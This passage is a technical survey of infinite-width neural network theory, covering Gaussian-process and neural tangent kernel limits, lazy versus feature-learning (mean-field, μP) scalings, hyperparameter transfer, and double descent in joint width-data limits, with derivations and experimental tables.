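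Radford Neal showed in 1994 that a network with one hidden layer and random weights becomes a Gaussian process as its width goes to infinity. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended this result to deep networks. The difficulty is that all the neurons in the second hidden layer take input from the same first layer, so at finite width they are not independent. But they are uncorrelated, because each has its own random weights, and they become jointly Gaussian when the first layer is infinitely wide. Uncorrelated, jointly Gaussian variables are independent, so the central limit theorem applies again at the next layer.

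Let C_k(x, x′) be the covariance between the values that the k-th affine map sends to a neuron on inputs x and x′. Leaving out the constants in the affine maps, which would only add their variance at each step, the covariances follow the recursion

C_1(x, x′) = g(x · x′)/a,

C_{k+1}(x, x′) = g E[σ(u)σ(u′)].

Here u and u′ are Gaussian with mean zero, variances C_k(x, x) and C_k(x′, x′), and covariance C_k(x, x′). The last function, C_ℓ, is the covariance of the network's outputs.

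For the ReLU, the average has a closed form. If φ is the angle whose cosine is the correlation between u and u′, then

E[σ(u)σ(u′)] = √(C_k(x, x)C_k(x′, x′)) · (sin φ + (π − φ)cos φ)/(2π).

With g = 2 and two perpendicular inputs scaled so that C_1(x, x) = 1, the variance stays at 1 in every layer, as setting φ to 0 shows. The correlation starts at 0, since φ is 90 degrees, and one ReLU step raises it to 1/π, or about 0.32. It reaches 0.49 after two steps, 0.60 after three and 0.87 after ten, so a deep random ReLU network produces highly correlated outputs even for perpendicular inputs.

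This derivation takes the layers to infinity one at a time, so the first layer is already infinite when the second begins to grow. In practice, hidden layers usually have similar widths. When they grow together, the second layer's neurons are never exactly Gaussian, and hence never exactly independent, and these small deviations could in principle distort the limit in the next layer. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the limit is the same when all the layers grow together, even at very different rates, provided that the activation is continuous and grows no faster than a straight line.

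They also measured how close finite networks are to the limit by comparing 2,000 random networks with 2,000 samples from the Gaussian process on ten inputs. The distance shrank as the width grew, but at any given width it was larger for deeper networks.

### A kernel that does not move

The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how a gradient step on one input affects the prediction on another, has a similar limit. In a finite network, the kernel at the start of training depends on the random weights. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that, as the widths go to infinity, this initial kernel converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation and the variance of the initial weights. They also proved that, for smooth activations, the kernel in this limit stays equal to that function throughout any fixed period of training.

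The limiting kernel K = K_ℓ also has a layer-by-layer recursion:

K_1(x, x′) = C_1(x, x′),

K_{k+1}(x, x′) = K_k(x, x′) · g E[σ′(u)σ′(u′)] + C_{k+1}(x, x′).

The first term comes from training all the layers below the newest one, and the second comes from training the newest layer. With one hidden layer, the first term is, up to a constant factor, the matrix K^∞ in Du and colleagues' proof, where only the hidden weights are trained.

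For the ReLU with g = 2, the factor g E[σ′(u)σ′(u′)] is 1 − φ/π. In a network with one hidden layer, two inputs at an angle φ then have

K = cos φ · (1 − φ/π) + (sin φ + (π − φ)cos φ)/π.

This is 2 for identical inputs, 1.29 at 45 degrees and 0.32 at 90 degrees.

Jacot and colleagues' proof takes the layer widths to infinity one at a time and covers only finite training times. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, removed both restrictions for ReLU networks with a result that holds at finite widths. They multiply the network's output by a small constant so that its initial predictions are close to zero. If the width is at least some polynomial in n, the depth, 1/λ₀ and the inverse of the allowed error, then with high probability the fully trained network's prediction on a given new input is within that error of the infinite network's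 prediction.

### The trained network as a formula

Under gradient flow on the loss ½‖r‖², the errors on the training points obey dr/dt = −Kr. When K is constant, the solution is r(t) = e^(−Kt)r(0). The prediction on a new input x changes at the rate −k(x)ᵀr(t), where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training points. Integrating e^(−Kt) over all time gives K⁻¹, so the final prediction is

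f_∞(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y + [f_0(x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹f_0(X)].

The symbols are:

- k(x), the vector of the n numbers K(x, x_i)
- K, the n × n matrix of kernel values between training points
- y, the vector of training labels
- f_0(x), the untrained network's output on x
- f_0(X), the vector of its outputs on the n training points

The first term is the kernel regression predictor, a sum of kernel values with weights K⁻¹y, which make it fit every training label exactly. The bracketed term is zero on the training points. Elsewhere it is noise from the random initialization, and it averages to zero over many initializations.

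For example, take the network with one hidden layer and two perpendicular training inputs labelled 1 and 0. The diagonal entries of K are 2 and the off-diagonal entries are 0.32, which gives weights of about 0.513 and −0.082. On an input halfway between the two, both kernel values are 1.29, so the average prediction is 1.29 × (0.513 − 0.082), or about 0.55.

Replacing K with the Gaussian-process covariance C_ℓ gives the average prediction of an infinitely wide network in which only the output layer trains. This is also the Bayesian prediction, the average over all random networks that fit the training data. Training every layer generally gives a different distribution of predictions, which does not correspond to Bayesian inference, as Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*.

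The same 2019 paper gives the rate at which finite networks approach the limit. If λ₀ is positive and the learning rate is below a threshold, the network's prediction on any input of length at most 1 stays within order 1/√m of its linearization throughout training. The proof also bounds the change in the kernel during training by order 1/√m, but in tests with three hidden layers and 128 images of digits, this change shrank roughly as 1/m. The kernel at the start of training differs from its infinite-width limit by order 1/√m. For a moderately wide network, most of the error in the infinite-width approximation therefore comes from the random initialization, and the network's own initial kernel predicts its training better than the infinite-width kernel does.

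These rates hold for a fixed training set size n. In the experiments, the gap between a network and its linearization grew with the size of the training set, so a width at which the linearization is accurate for 128 images may be too small for 50,000.

### What theorists use it for

We can use the kernel K to predict what a network learns first. The part of the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ shrinks like e^(−λt). For 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest eigenvalues (after dividing the kernel matrix by n) were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first eigenvector was almost constant across the images, so the network corrects its average prediction about 42 times as fast as the next-fastest part of the error.

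They then set a target that differed from the network's initial output only along the second eigenvector. An infinitely wide network would approach this target in a straight line. They trained networks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 neurons per layer, and the wider ones deviated less from the line. Unexpectedly, the narrower networks converged faster, possibly because their kernels grew during training, which acts like a larger learning rate.

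The eigenvalues also matter for test error. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) cites a bound on test error proportional to √(yᵀK⁻¹y/n). The term yᵀK⁻¹y is large when the label vector y has a large component along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. For the earlier pair of inputs 1 degree apart, with eigenvalues of 0.997 and 0.0029, this term is about 2 if both labels are 1 and about 700 if they are 1 and −1. The bound is therefore lower for functions that give similar inputs similar values.

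More detailed calculations give learning curves, which show how test error falls as n grows. For a general target function, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the input dimension (the curse of dimensionality). Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, shows that infinitely wide convolutional networks can avoid this curse when the target is local, meaning that it is built from functions of small patches of the input.

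The covariance recursion also helps in choosing an initialization. In a ReLU network without biases, each hidden layer multiplies the variance by g/2. The variance therefore stays constant at g = 2, but over twenty hidden layers it shrinks by a factor of about a million at g = 1 and grows by the same factor at g = 4. For tanh, a similar boundary separates weight variances that make all inputs look alike from those that make similar inputs look unrelated. In 2017, Lee and colleagues computed the Gaussian-process predictor for a grid of variances and found that test accuracy was best along this boundary and fell faster away from it in deeper networks.

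### Kernels against finite networks

The limit describes the course of training best when learning rates are small. In 2019, Lee and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons to tell horses from planes in 256 CIFAR-10 images. Its predictions, individual weights, and training and test losses closely followed those of the linearized network. The agreement also held for a convolutional residual network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all of CIFAR-10. A channel is the convolutional counterpart of a neuron, so this network behaved almost linearly at a width far below n.

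Final accuracy is a harder test. Arora and colleagues computed the exact kernels of convolutional networks and compared their accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of finite networks with 1,024 channels. They trained the networks without data augmentation, weight decay and other aids that the kernels lack. Some of the networks used global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions in the image before the output layer. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

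| Weight layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97 | 64.47 | 63.81 | 70.47 |
| 4 | 60.20 | 65.52 | 80.93 | 75.93 |
| 6 | 64.11 | 66.03 | 83.75 | 76.73 |
| 11 | 69.48 | 65.90 | 82.92 | 77.43 |
| 21 | 75.57 | 64.09 | 83.30 | 77.08 |

The kernels outperform finite-width networks at three layers but do worse at 11 and 21. Arora and colleagues concluded that finite width has benefits and that theories of the kernel regime probably can't fully explain the success of neural networks.

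They also proposed using kernels to choose architectures, because kernels computed from only 2,000 images ranked the designs much as the full experiments did. The small kernels correctly rank designs with pooling higher, by 8 or 9 points, but they are a poor guide to depth. Without pooling, both the small and the full kernels do best with six layers, yet the finite network reaches 64.11 percent at that depth and 75.57 percent with 21 layers.

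Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, examined where the differences come from. They trained baseline networks with three layers of 2,048 neurons or eight convolutional layers of 512 channels on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the squared loss and a small constant learning rate to stay close to the theory. They also averaged the predictions of 64 networks trained from different random starts. Test accuracies are in percent.

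| Architecture | Single network | Average of 64 networks | NTK | Gaussian-process kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.82 | about 58 | 58.05 | 58.61 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 56.68 | about 67 | 66.64 | 66.69 |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80.26 | about 84 | 76.97 | 78.0 |

The closed-form prediction suggests why averaging helps so much in the first two rows. A single network's prediction includes the random bracket, which the kernel predictor omits, and averaging over 64 random initializations nearly cancels it. Subtracting a network's initial output from its predictions removes the same noise, and this alone raised the fully connected network to 53.22 percent. So the kernel outperforms a single fully connected network mostly because it lacks this noise. Noise cannot explain why the pooled networks beat their kernels even without averaging.

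In the same experiments, the Gaussian-process kernel, which corresponds to training only the output layer, usually did at least as well as the NTK, which corresponds to training every layer. So training the hidden layers brought no consistent benefit in the infinite-width limit.

Ordinary training practices also move finite networks away from the limit. Weight decay draws the parameters towards zero rather than their starting values, and learning rates above the threshold push the network out of the region where its linearization is accurate. With weight decay, a large learning rate and early stopping, the convolutional network without pooling, using the theory's scaling of weights, reached 77.47 percent, almost 11 points above its kernel. The fully connected network reached only about 55 percent with the same changes, still below its kernel.

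The size of the training set matters too. Arora (2019) reports in *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* that with 10 to 640 CIFAR-10 training images, a convolutional kernel beat ResNet-34, a standard residual network, by 1 to 3 percent. With more data, the finite network tends to do better. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), Nikhil Vyas, Yamini Bansal and Preetum Nakkiran found that in several realistic settings, test error fell as a steeper power of the training set size n for finite networks than for their kernels. If that continues, the gap widens with every increase in data.

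These failures are compatible with Marreddy and Liu's 2026 finding that a constant-kernel formula closely matches the training loss. A kernel can describe how quickly a network fits its training set and still give wrong predictions on new images.

### Representations that do not change

The main objection to this limit is that the hidden layers learn no new representation of the data. During training, each hidden neuron's output on a given input changes by an amount that shrinks to zero as m grows. In the limit, training therefore does not change the correlations between the hidden representations of different inputs. These correlations follow from the recursion for C_k, which contains the inputs but not the labels. The *Lecture notes* by Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) make this point about the Gaussian-process limit and add that the NTK captures only weak representation learning,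 because it is accurate only for small changes in the weights.

The hidden layers also train, even though each layer's representation stays the same. In the ReLU example with g = 2, K(x, x) = ℓ, and the output layer contributes 1. With ten weight layers, the hidden layers therefore account for nine tenths of the initial speed at which a gradient step on x changes the prediction on x.

Suppose we pretrain an infinitely wide network on a million labelled photographs, then freeze its hidden layers and train a new output layer for a second task. Its average predictions will be the same as if the hidden layers had been random, because pretraining does not change the covariance C_ℓ. Pretraining of this kind is useful in practice, so the limit fails to capture an important benefit of training the hidden layers.

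Extra width can remove a useful property of convolutional networks. Sharing weights across positions should help them recognize an object that has moved, but without pooling, it has no effect on the infinite network's predictions. In their 2020 experiments, Lee and colleagues shifted the test images and found that a wide convolutional network without pooling lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one. A narrower network of the same design, with 128 channels instead of 512 and with weight decay, lost accuracy much more slowly.

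Whether the kernel stays fixed at infinite width depends on how the output scales with the width, as lazy training does at finite width.

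## Infinite-width limits in which features are learned

How an extremely wide network trains depends on how its output is scaled as well as on its width. If the output of a network with one hidden layer of width m carries a factor of 1/√m, the kernel stays fixed during training at infinite width. With a factor of 1/m, the neurons move substantially however wide the network is, and the hidden layer learns features.

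### How far each neuron moves

Suppose we replace the factor 1/√m in Du and colleagues' ReLU network with a general factor c, so that f(x) = c Σ s_r σ(w_r · x). About half of the m neurons are active on x. If the weight vector of each active neuron moves a distance d in the direction that raises the output, f(x) rises by at most about cmd/2. To raise the output by 1, d must therefore be at least about 2/(cm).

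| Width m | Distance with c = 1/√m | Distance with c = 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 2 |

Before training, w_r · x is typically of size 1. With the factor 1/√m, a wide network can fit its labels while each neuron's output on x barely changes, whereas with 1/m these outputs must change by more than their initial size.

With the factor 1/m, the initial output is of order 1/√m, so it vanishes as the network widens. The learning rate must grow in proportion to m, because the smaller kernel would otherwise slow training.

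### Laziness at any width

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that laziness comes from the scale of the output, not from the number of parameters. Training is lazy if the loss falls substantially before the Jacobian J changes much. For the squared loss, this happens if

κ = ‖r(0)‖ · ‖D²F‖ / ‖J‖²

is much smaller than 1 at the start, where r(0) is the vector of initial errors and D²F contains the second derivatives of the predictions. Multiplying the output by α multiplies both J and D²F by α. If the initial output is zero, r(0) does not change, and κ falls like 1/α. For the earlier toy network αvw, which was lazy at α = 100, κ is exactly 1/α. The argument applies to any smooth model, whatever its size.

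For networks with one hidden layer of smooth neurons, Chizat and colleagues show that κ is on average at most of order 1/√m + 1/(cm). With c = 1/√m, both terms vanish as m grows, so training becomes lazy. With c = 1/m, the second term stays at 1.

Simon and colleagues illustrate this with a ReLU network of 200 neurons, trained on two-dimensional inputs to match a teacher with three neurons. They multiply the network's output by α/m and vary α while keeping the width fixed. With α = 0.1, the neurons' weights grew and clustered around the teacher's directions. With α = 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

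This reproduces an experiment in which Chizat and colleagues varied the size of the initial weights instead of α. Changing either has the same effect in ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no bias terms, because doubling every weight multiplies the output by four. In a version with 100 inputs, 50 neurons and 1,000 training points, test loss rose with the size of the initial weights until it reached that of the linearized network.

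They also trained widened convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, both normally and lazily (α = 10⁷). A VGG-11 network reached 89.7 percent test accuracy with normal training and 61.7 percent with lazy training, and a ResNet reached 91.0 and 56.7 percent. But the lazy networks also reached only 61.0 and 55.0 percent on the training set, because their kernels were badly conditioned, so part of the gap comes from slow optimization rather than missing features. The exact convolutional kernels that Arora and colleagues computed reached about 77 percent test accuracy.

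### Neurons as a distribution

With the factor 1/m, the network's output is an average over its neurons. Let θ_i stand for all the weights of neuron i, and φ(x; θ_i) for its contribution, including its output weight. Then

f(x) = (1/m) Σ φ(x; θ_i) = ∫ φ(x; θ) dρ(θ),

where ρ is the distribution of the neurons over possible weights. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, compare the neurons to the particles of a gas. When there are very many, a density describes the gas well enough, and nobody needs to track single particles. Theorists call this the mean-field limit. Grant Rotskoff and Eric Vanden-Eijnden, Justin Sirignano and Konstantinos Spiliopoulos, and Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach studied it independently the same year.

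During training, each neuron moves downhill on the function

Ψ(θ) = average over the data of (f(x) − y) φ(x; θ).

All neurons share the same Ψ, and they influence one another only through f. With a suitable unit of time, the distribution follows the equation

∂ρ/∂t = ∇ · (ρ∇Ψ),

which describes a fluid whose velocity at θ is −∇Ψ(θ). As the distribution moves, f changes, and so does Ψ.

Mei and colleagues prove that SGD follows this equation closely if the width is much larger than the number of weights per neuron and the learning rate is much smaller than the inverse of that number. They assume that training uses each example only once, so the width does not have to exceed the number of examples. In one test, a network with 40 inputs and 800 neurons learned to distinguish two Gaussian clouds with the same center but different spreads. The lengths of the weight vectors followed the predicted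 distribution throughout training.

The equation also covers lazy training. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (2019) multiplies the output by α and, for a given error, divides each neuron's speed by α. If α is large, the neurons then hardly move, but the predictions change about as fast as before.

### When the mean-field limit reaches a global minimum

The prediction f is linear in the distribution ρ, so the squared loss is convex in ρ. Convexity would guarantee that training reaches the global minimum if training could change ρ freely. But each neuron's weights can only change continuously, so training can still stop at a distribution with higher loss.

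The earlier three-point example, in which every neuron has input weight 0, shows how. For a neuron with input weight w and output weight v, writing u = e^w again gives

Ψ = vu(1 − u)²/3.

The gradient is zero at u = 1 for every v, so none of the neurons moves. But if even a small fraction of the neurons had other input weights, their output weights would start to fall, and so would the loss. Training therefore doesn't get stuck here when the starting distribution is more varied.

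Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, turned this idea into a theorem about infinitely many neurons under gradient flow. Its main conditions are:

- The loss is convex in the predictions.
- Rescaling a neuron's output weight, or all its weights for the ReLU, rescales its contribution.
- The initial distribution covers all possible input weights for the sigmoid, or all directions for the ReLU.

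The result also requires a technical smoothness condition, and the ReLU version uses a modified parameterization to avoid kinks. Under these conditions, if the distribution converges, its limit is a global minimum. If the training set is finite with distinct inputs and the weights are not penalized, this limit fits the training data perfectly.

The theorem does not prove that the distribution converges, and it gives no rate in training time or in the number of neurons. No finite network satisfies the covering condition exactly. In the paper's experiment with a four-neuron ReLU teacher, training failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and 100.

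Mei and colleagues avoid assuming convergence by adding noise and weight decay to SGD. They prove that training then gets close to a global minimum in a number of steps that doesn't depend on the width, though it may depend on the input dimension. The kernel limit gives an explicit convergence rate for ordinary gradient flow, but only because the features are fixed.

### Deep networks

In a deep network, each layer needs its own scaling. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) classified the scalings in which the size of the initial weights, the learning rate and a fixed multiplier for each layer all vary as powers of the width. Some of these scalings make the network's values blow up as the width grows, and others prevent training from changing the network's function. For every remaining scaling, in the infinite-width limit, either the last hidden layer's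 outputs change during training or a fixed kernel describes the training, but never both.

The standard scaling used in common software belongs to the kernel group. Its learning rate must shrink like 1/m to keep training from blowing up, and the features then stay fixed in the infinite-width limit. The classification applies when the number of training steps does not grow with the width. It describes how training behaves but does not prove that training fits the data.

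A linear network with one input, used in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), shows the problem. Its output is (V · U)x, where U and V are vectors with m entries. Under the standard scaling, the entries of U have variance 1 and those of V have variance 1/m. For x = 1, label 1 and the loss ½(f − 1)², one gradient step changes the output by about

η(1 − f)(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) ≈ η(1 − f)(m + 1).

The best learning rate for this step is therefore about 1/m. If we tune it at width 100 and reuse it at width 10,000, the step is 100 times too large. Dividing the learning rate by m solves this, but then nearly all the change comes from V. At width 10,000, each entry of U moves by only about a millionth.

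Now let the entries of V have variance 1/m², and use the learning rate η/m for V and ηm for U. The output starts near zero and changes by about

η(‖U‖²/m + m‖V‖²) ≈ 2η.

Both layers contribute equally, the entries of U move by about η, and the best value of η for this step is ½ at every large width.

Yang and Hu generalized this scaling to deep networks and named it the maximal update parameterization, or μP, because every layer changes as much as it can without diverging. With one hidden layer, μP is equivalent to the mean-field scaling. *Tensor Programs V* gives the rules below for SGD and for Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Here a is the input dimension, and every learning rate is also multiplied by a common factor η.

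| Setting | Input weights | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial variance | 1/a | 1/m | 1/m² |
| SGD learning rate | m | 1 | 1/m |
| Adam learning rate | 1 | 1/m | 1/m |

In the standard scaling, the output weights are initialized with variance 1/m, and the learning rates do not depend on the width m. Constants can be chosen so that the two scalings agree at some base width. They then differ only in how the initialization variances and learning rates change as the network grows, so a single network does not belong to one scaling or the other.

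Even under μP, each hidden weight changes little relative to its initial size, starting at order 1/√m and moving by only order 1/m. But a neuron sums over m inputs. The contributions from the random initial weights largely cancel in this sum, while those from the changes add up because the changes are aligned with the inputs. Both therefore contribute an amount of order 1 to the sum.

Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, gives a nonrigorous derivation in which requiring stable training and a contribution from every layer leaves only one free choice, an exponent q between 0 and ½. In a network of width m, each hidden neuron's output then changes by order m^(q − ½) during training. The kernel limit has q = 0 and μP has q = ½. At infinite width, every q below ½ is lazy, but at finite width the transition is gradual. With q = 0.4 and 10,000 neurons, the change is still of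 order 0.4, far from negligible.

*A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) derives μP from a condition on how much the weight matrices and their updates can stretch a vector. It proves that, for almost every learning rate, μP is the only stable scaling in Yang and Hu's family that satisfies this condition throughout training.

Unlike the kernel limit, the μP limit can benefit from pretraining. Yang and Hu computed the μP limit exactly for Word2Vec, an early method for learning a vector for each word from text. In this limit, the vectors for American cities were separated from those for states, while in the kernel limit the vectors were essentially random. The μP limit also did better on word analogies than the kernel limit or finite-width networks, and the finite-width networks approached its performance as they widened.

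### Tuning a narrow network for a wide one

If the best learning rate settles to a fixed value as the width grows, practitioners can find it with less compute on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one. *Tensor Programs V* tested this on CIFAR-10 with ReLU networks of two hidden layers. Under the standard scaling, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192, and the narrowest network's best rate gave very poor results on the widest one. Under μP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192.

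The paper then applied the method to language models. With settings tuned on a 13-million-parameter model, BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters, beat its published results. The whole search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. With settings tuned on a 40-million-parameter model, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters also beat its published results, and the search took 7 percent of the compute used to train it. These comparisons use published scores, so they do not separate the benefit of better tuning from other differences in training.

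Weight decay and dropout, which limit overfitting, do not transfer in this way. Transfer across depth, batch size and training time had support only from experiments on transformers.

In *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024) describe tests of how quickly networks approach the μP limit, using image datasets with millions of examples and a text dataset. Networks of different realistic widths had nearly the same loss curves, learned representations and even predictions on single test examples. In another test, widening a convolutional network from 64 channels made test loss worse under the kernel scaling and better under μP.

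If wider networks do better once their features can change, the kernels' weakness probably comes from frozen features and not from infinite width. That would weaken Arora and colleagues' conclusion that finite width has benefits.

The existence of a limit explains why the best settings eventually stop changing as the width grows, but not why they stop changing at widths far smaller than the training set. Simon and colleagues cite evidence from Noci and colleagues (2024), Ghosh and colleagues (2025) and Hayou (2025) that, under μP, a few eigenvalue statistics settle quickly with width and approximately determine the best settings.

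### Which features, and why they generalize

Hyperparameter transfer is arguably the clearest practical success of infinite-width theory, because it gives engineers a testable rule that saves computing time on large models. Simon and colleagues write that theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning, but they consider the work on hyperparameter transfer highly successful.

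But the rules of μP concern only the size of the changes in each layer. The table does not depend on the data, so it would be the same for random labels. The minimal definition of feature learning requires only that hidden representations change, so representations that drifted in useless directions would also meet it. The scaling rules therefore cannot predict which features a network learns or explain why those features work on new data. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of a feature among the field's open problems, and Karkada suggests that the major open problem is to understand feature learning as well as we understand the kernel regime.

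The limit contains more information than the scaling rules because the labels enter the mean-field equation through Ψ. In simple cases, theorists can work out which features are learned. When the target depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input, the first layer's weights grow along those directions. Yang and Hu cite a proof that the mean-field limit, unlike the kernel limit, can exploit such structure, which gives error bounds that do not depend on the full input dimension. For realistic data, there is no known counterpart to the kernel regression formula, so finding out which features the limit learns generally requires simulating the training.

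## Limits in which width and data grow together

Both kinds of infinite-width limit, with a fixed kernel or with features that change, hold the training set fixed while the network grows. The width becomes infinitely large relative to the number of training points n, so the network can fit any labels on distinct inputs. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) notes that feature-learning limits of this kind describe wide convolutional networks well on simple tasks like CIFAR-10, but are "overly optimistic" when there is a lot of data relative to the size of the model. These limits also can't show how test loss depends on the number of parameters, because that number is always infinite.

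In a joint limit, width and data go to infinity at a fixed relative rate. The number of training points can grow in proportion to the width m or to the number of parameters p, and the two choices lead to different theories.

### Why the order of the limits matters

Let H be an m × n matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers, a crude stand-in for the outputs of m random neurons on n training points. The corresponding kernel matrix is G = HᵀH/m. Each entry of G is an average over m neurons, so it is within order 1/√m of the corresponding entry of the identity matrix. What happens to the eigenvalues of G depends on how m and n grow:

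- If m goes to infinity with n fixed, G becomes the identity and every eigenvalue is 1.
- If n goes to infinity with m fixed, G has rank at most m, so nearly all its eigenvalues are zero.
- If both go to infinity with n/m equal to a constant r, the nonzero eigenvalues spread over the interval from (1 − √r)² to (1 + √r)². This is the Marchenko–Pastur law.

The interval runs from 0.81 to 1.21 when r = 0.01, from 0.25 to 2.25 when r = 0.25, and from 0 to 4 when r = 1. Multiplying both m and n by a thousand does not narrow these intervals. Each entry of G still converges to that of the identity, but the n² small errors add up to a change in the eigenvalues that does not vanish. The limit therefore depends on the ratio n/m.

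The same law describes the singular values of a wide network's weight matrices before training. Lauditi and colleagues show that on simple tasks, training leaves most singular values where they were and pushes a few out of the interval. On tasks with many outputs, such as language modelling, training reshapes the whole distribution.

### Double descent

The interval reaches zero when n = m, and fitting data requires inverting the matrix. Linear regression on p random Gaussian features shows the consequence. Suppose the labels contain independent noise with variance s², and we choose the least-squares solution, or the one with the smallest weights if several fit exactly. On a new input, the noise in the training labels then adds on average

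s²p/(n − p − 1) if p < n − 1, and s²n/(p − n − 1) if p > n + 1

to the squared error. For n = 100, this gives:

| Parameters p | Added error, in multiples of s² |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

When the number of parameters p is close to the number of training examples n, there is essentially only one exact fit, and its weights must be huge to reproduce the noise. With many more parameters, there are many exact fits, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the effect of the noise across many parameters. As p grows, test error falls, rises to a peak near p = n and then falls again, a curve that Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named double descent in 2019.

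This peak vanishes if the labels contain no noise and the model can represent the target. A penalty on the weights also limits it. If we add γ times the squared length of the weight vector to the summed squared error, the noise contributes at most s²/(4γ) for each of the min(n, p) directions that the data determine. With n = 100 and γ = 100, the total is at most 0.25s² for any p, although the penalty also shrinks the part of the fit that reflects the target.

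When the number of training points n varies and the number of parameters p is fixed, a neural network's test error peaks where n is comparable to p, while the test error of ordinary linear regression peaks where n equals the input dimension a. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) argues that people often conflate the two peaks because both occur where the model can only just fit its data.

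### A second peak at widths near n

Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions*, found that test error can rise again much further into the overparameterized range. They studied regression with the neural tangent kernel of a random one-hidden-layer network, using Gaussian inputs and letting a, m and n grow in proportion, so the parameter count p is of order n².

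The kernel matrix K is the sum of a hidden-layer matrix of rank at most am and an output-layer matrix of rank at most m. The hidden-layer matrix can reach full rank once p is about n, where the first peak occurs. The output-layer matrix can reach full rank only once m is about n, and near that width its smallest eigenvalues are close to zero, as in the Gaussian example. If only the output layer trains, p equals m and the result is an ordinary double-descent peak.

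When both layers train, the hidden-layer matrix softens this second peak. Let v be the variance of the initial output weights. Adlam and Pennington show that in the joint limit we can replace the hidden-layer matrix with

v(E[σ′²] − E[σ′]²) · I + vE[σ′]² · XᵀX/a,

where X is the matrix of training inputs and the averages are over a standard Gaussian. For the ReLU, the first coefficient is v/4. Adding a multiple of the identity to K has the same effect as a penalty on the weights, so what remains is a modest hump. It grows as v shrinks and becomes a sharp spike as v approaches zero.

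They checked this on a ReLU network with 750 inputs and 6,000 training points. Kernel regression and gradient descent on the network both gave a peak in test error near width 8, where there are roughly as many parameters as training points, and a hump near width 6,000, where the network has about 4.5 million parameters. The two methods agreed more closely at larger widths, where training changes the kernel less.

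The hump appears only when the labels are noisy enough, but even clean labels can act like noisy ones. When n is proportional to a, kernel regression can learn only the linear part of the target, so the nonlinear part acts like noise. The untrained network's random output adds further noise, which is often the largest source of error in very wide networks.

Infinite width was usually best in these experiments, but with 24,000 points, 6,000 inputs and very noisy labels, test error was lowest at a width between the two transitions.

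### Data in proportion to width

Adlam and Pennington's kernel stays fixed by definition. In a real network with n proportional to m, training can in principle change the kernel by a finite amount, but in fully connected networks with the standard scaling this change has little effect on predictions.

Qianyi Li and Haim Sompolinsky showed this in 2021 for deep linear networks. Their Bayesian approach averages over all possible parameters instead of following gradient descent. It gives more weight to parameters that are likely under the initial distribution and fit the data well. A temperature T sets how much misfit to allow, and at T = 0 only exact fits count. In Helias and colleagues' summary, the kernel behaves as if only its overall scale had changed from the Gaussian-process limit.

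Let C be the Gaussian-process kernel matrix of the training points, c(x) the vector of kernel values between them and a new input x, and Q the factor by which the kernel changes. The average prediction is

Qc(x)ᵀ(QC + T·I)⁻¹y = c(x)ᵀ(C + (T/Q)·I)⁻¹y.

The right-hand side is the prediction of the original kernel at temperature T/Q. The labels influence Q, but they cannot make the kernel give some directions of the data more weight than others. At T = 0, Q cancels and the average prediction doesn't change.

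Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025), in *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, looked inside nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, for which the same rescaling holds. Let C_ij be the average product of a random neuron's outputs on points i and j, and let the output weights have variance 1/m. At T = 0, training changes this average to

C_ij − C_ij/m + y_i y_j/(Qm).

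Each change is of order 1/m, too small to notice for any one pair of points. But the last term is positive for every pair with the same label and negative for every other pair. Suppose half the labels are 1 and half −1. The squared distance between the two classes' average hidden vectors is then

D² = (4m/n²) Σ y_i y_j × (the average product for i and j),

and the last term adds (4m/n²) · n²/(Qm) = 4/Q. This contribution stays finite however large the network and the dataset become.

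For 1,000 images of airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10, D² was largest at an intermediate temperature. This peak nearly disappeared when the labels were random or when the network's width was much larger than the number of images. Training also created correlations between a neuron's incoming weights, and these correlations grew almost linearly with n/m. The features therefore depend on the labels, although this can't be seen from the average prediction alone.

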